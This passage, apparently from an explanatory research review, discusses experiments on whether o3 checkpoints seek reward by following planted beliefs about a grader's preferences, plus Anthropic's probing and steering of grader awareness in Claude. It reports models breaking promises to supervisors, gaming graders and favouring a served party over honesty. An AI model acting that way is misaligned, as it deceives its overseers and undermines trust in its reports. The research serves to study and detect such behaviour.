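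These models are less certain positive controls than the organisms, because a model can cheat out of narrow habit without considering a grader. But the documents never mentioned the ways these models cheated, so a narrow habit would not explain why the models became more responsive to a grader's preferences about loops.

### Keeping a promise

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The new documents described situations in which a restriction blocks a task. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps the two preferences.

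In the test, the model could finish a coding task only by using a particular tool, but it first had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers recorded how often the model made the promise and then broke it, in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
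|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

For coding styles, the researchers mostly report a log-odds gap, because percentage points can hide an effect. A model that already uses double quotes 95% of the time can increase its use by only five points, however much it wants to please someone. The odds of an outcome with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

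logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Let *p*₁ be the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the rival opposes it, and *p*₂ the rate when their preferences are reversed. The gap is then

logit(*p*₁) − logit(*p*₂).

For the late checkpoint, this gives

ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) ≈ 1.90 − (−2.31) ≈ 4.2,

and for the early one

ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76) ≈ −0.41 − (−1.15) ≈ 0.75.

Changing the belief about the grader therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and by about two at the early one. A rate of 0% or 100% would make the gap infinite, so the researchers added one imaginary attempt with each outcome before calculating the rates. With 300 attempts, this barely changes the figures. They also recalculated the coding-style results in percentage points, and the gap still grew during training.

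The documents also affected honesty in other ways. The early checkpoint broke its promise more often before it read any documents than it did under either belief, so even the documents in which the grader rewarded finishing made it more honest. The researchers suspect that all the documents drew attention to promises and honesty. Comparing the two copies should largely cancel out any effect they share, but it would not cancel out the effect of a difference between the two sets of documents.

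The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before the document training. Perhaps the model already assumed that graders reward finishing, so the documents in the first condition added nothing new. If so, the important change was the fall to 9% when it learned otherwise. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report. The gap between the two conditions was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

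### Knowing, recalling and caring

A model will show a gap in the grader's favour only if it has learned which party wants what, because the two copies' documents differ mainly in how they pair the parties with the preferences. It must also give the grader's wishes more weight than the rival's. A gap is therefore evidence that the model both represents the grader's preferences and cares about them.

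Comparing checkpoints helps to separate knowing what the grader prefers from acting on it. When the researchers asked directly, every o3 checkpoint identified the grader's preferred style with almost perfect accuracy. The late checkpoint acted on that knowledge more, so better knowledge of the grader cannot explain the increase.

But a model also has to recall what it has learned while it is working, and the late checkpoint did this more often. On ten of the task sets, about 1% of the responses with the longest reasoning mentioned a preference from the documents at the early checkpoint, and 11% did at the late one. On the other four sets, almost all such mentions were about the grader. If a model recalls that the grader rewards single quotes but not that the leadership wants double quotes, it isn't choosing between them. It might even assume that everyone wants single quotes, which would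 be belief transfer again.

Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled a preference correctly, and the gap still grew. This does not fully answer the objection, because a response could pass the filter by mentioning only the grader. The filter also kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of the ten sets. Responses in which the model correctly recalls both preferences and then follows one of them would be the most informative. In an example the researchers print from the promise test, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership condemns broken commitments, considers how its work will be graded, and breaks its promise. They chose this example as an illustration, so it does not show how common such reasoning is.

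Recall was uneven in the model organisms too. After one run of document training, the organism that served OpenAI's leadership almost always remembered what the leadership wanted but gave EU law's preference correctly only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, its recall rose to 100%. They conclude that it had learned both preferences but favoured the party it served. They also examined 312 of its answers about EU law. In 18%, the model recalled both preferences and then gave the wrong answer to please the leadership, but in another 33% it mixed up who wanted what. Training on two opposing sets of documents may therefore also have blurred the beliefs it was meant to instil.

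The model could show the same pattern without caring what the grader wants, because the idea of a grader may be closer to programming than the idea of an executive or a law. As o3 became a better programmer, a coding task might have reminded it more strongly of the grader documents and the style they described. The researchers think this explanation is less likely because the ten additional sets of tasks involved ethical conflicts as well as code, but the model still had to write code in all of them. A better control, which they propose but have not run, would set the grader against Python's official style guide. If the late checkpoint still followed the grader, closeness to programming could not be the reason.

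Even if the model cares about the grader's preferences, it may want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The definition of reward-seeking covers both. The model also doesn't have to think of the grader as an agent with a goal. It could treat "the grader rewards single quotes" as a fact about a scoring system. To test whether the model cares about the score or about what the grader wants, the documents could describe a grader that wants double quotes but, because of a fault, mistakes single quotes for double and so rewards them. A model that cared about the score would use single quotes, and one that cared about what the grader wanted would use double.

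### Document effects and null results

Some documents may also have been more believable than others. Højmark and colleagues accept that this could bias the result for a single model, but say it cannot explain changes between checkpoints. In fact it could. If the late checkpoint had become more doubtful that executives care about quotation marks, but not that graders do, the gap would have grown without any change in whose preferences the model follows. The researchers checked for this by asking both checkpoints to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were lower by less than a point, with similar drops for all four parties. This makes that explanation less likely, though a model's rating of a document may not reflect how much it learns from training on it.

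They also searched about 80,000 responses for signs that a model suspected its new beliefs were fake, and found one possible case. The search could not detect unstated suspicion.

A null result would be much harder to interpret than a gap. It could mean that the model does not care about its grader, or that the method did not work on that model, since the researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked. In the promise test, for example, Kimi K2.5 almost never used one of the two ways of handling errors, whatever the documents said the grader wanted. But only about 1% of its responses in those runs mentioned anything from the documents, so the lack of an effect is little evidence of what it cared about. The toddlers who did not anticipate even an informed actor's reach posed the same problem.

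To take a null result seriously, researchers would need evidence that the model recalled both preferences during the task, not just when asked about them. They would also need to show that the same documents produced a gap in a copy of that model trained to please the grader.

The positive results are also limited. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so a model that follows its grader when writing code may not do so in conversation.

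### Representations of grading in Claude

All this evidence comes from behaviour, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying network, describes experiments on a model's activations. Anthropic ran them on another version of the model, which it says differed in important ways from the final one.

The researchers took activations from 50 random points in each of a set of coding transcripts and used a natural language autoencoder to translate them into short descriptions. A Claude model then judged whether each description referred to being graded. Many did, especially in the training tasks that Anthropic considered most open to gaming, although the model being studied rarely mentioned a grader in its own text. Most of these descriptions suggested only a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but some suggested that the model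 was considering how a grader would see its choices. Both kinds became more common during training.

These descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic checked them with simple probes. It compared the activations produced by "The Assistant is writing code:" with those produced by versions in which the Assistant was in training and would be graded. The difference gave a direction, and transcripts that the first method had marked as showing grader awareness lay further along it. A third method, which breaks activations down into simpler features, failed to measure grader awareness.

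Anthropic then steered the model away from three directions of this kind during coding tasks. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. Its training reward for behaviour also fell, which fits the idea that it had acquired these habits because graders rewarded them. Anthropic describes the effects as mainly superficial and saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

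As a control, the researchers also steered with a direction taken from two sentences about a train, one saying it arrived at the station and the other saying it left. This control is rather distant, because the sentences have nothing to do with code or AI. One of the sentences used to find the grading directions mentioned code style as well as the judge, so steering against it could have changed the model's style directly. A sentence about style that didn't mention a judge would have been a closer control.

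The experiment also changed whether the model represented that it was being graded, not what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues similarly describe Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking. A more specific test would use patching to change the model's representation from "the grader rewards loops" to "the grader rewards comprehensions" and check whether its code changed to match.

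Grader awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's everyday use of the model, which may partly explain why the model presented its work differently in training. But something else about the training prompts must also have encouraged these presentation habits. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more like real requests, the habits became less common and the reward fell, while grader awareness decreased only modestly.
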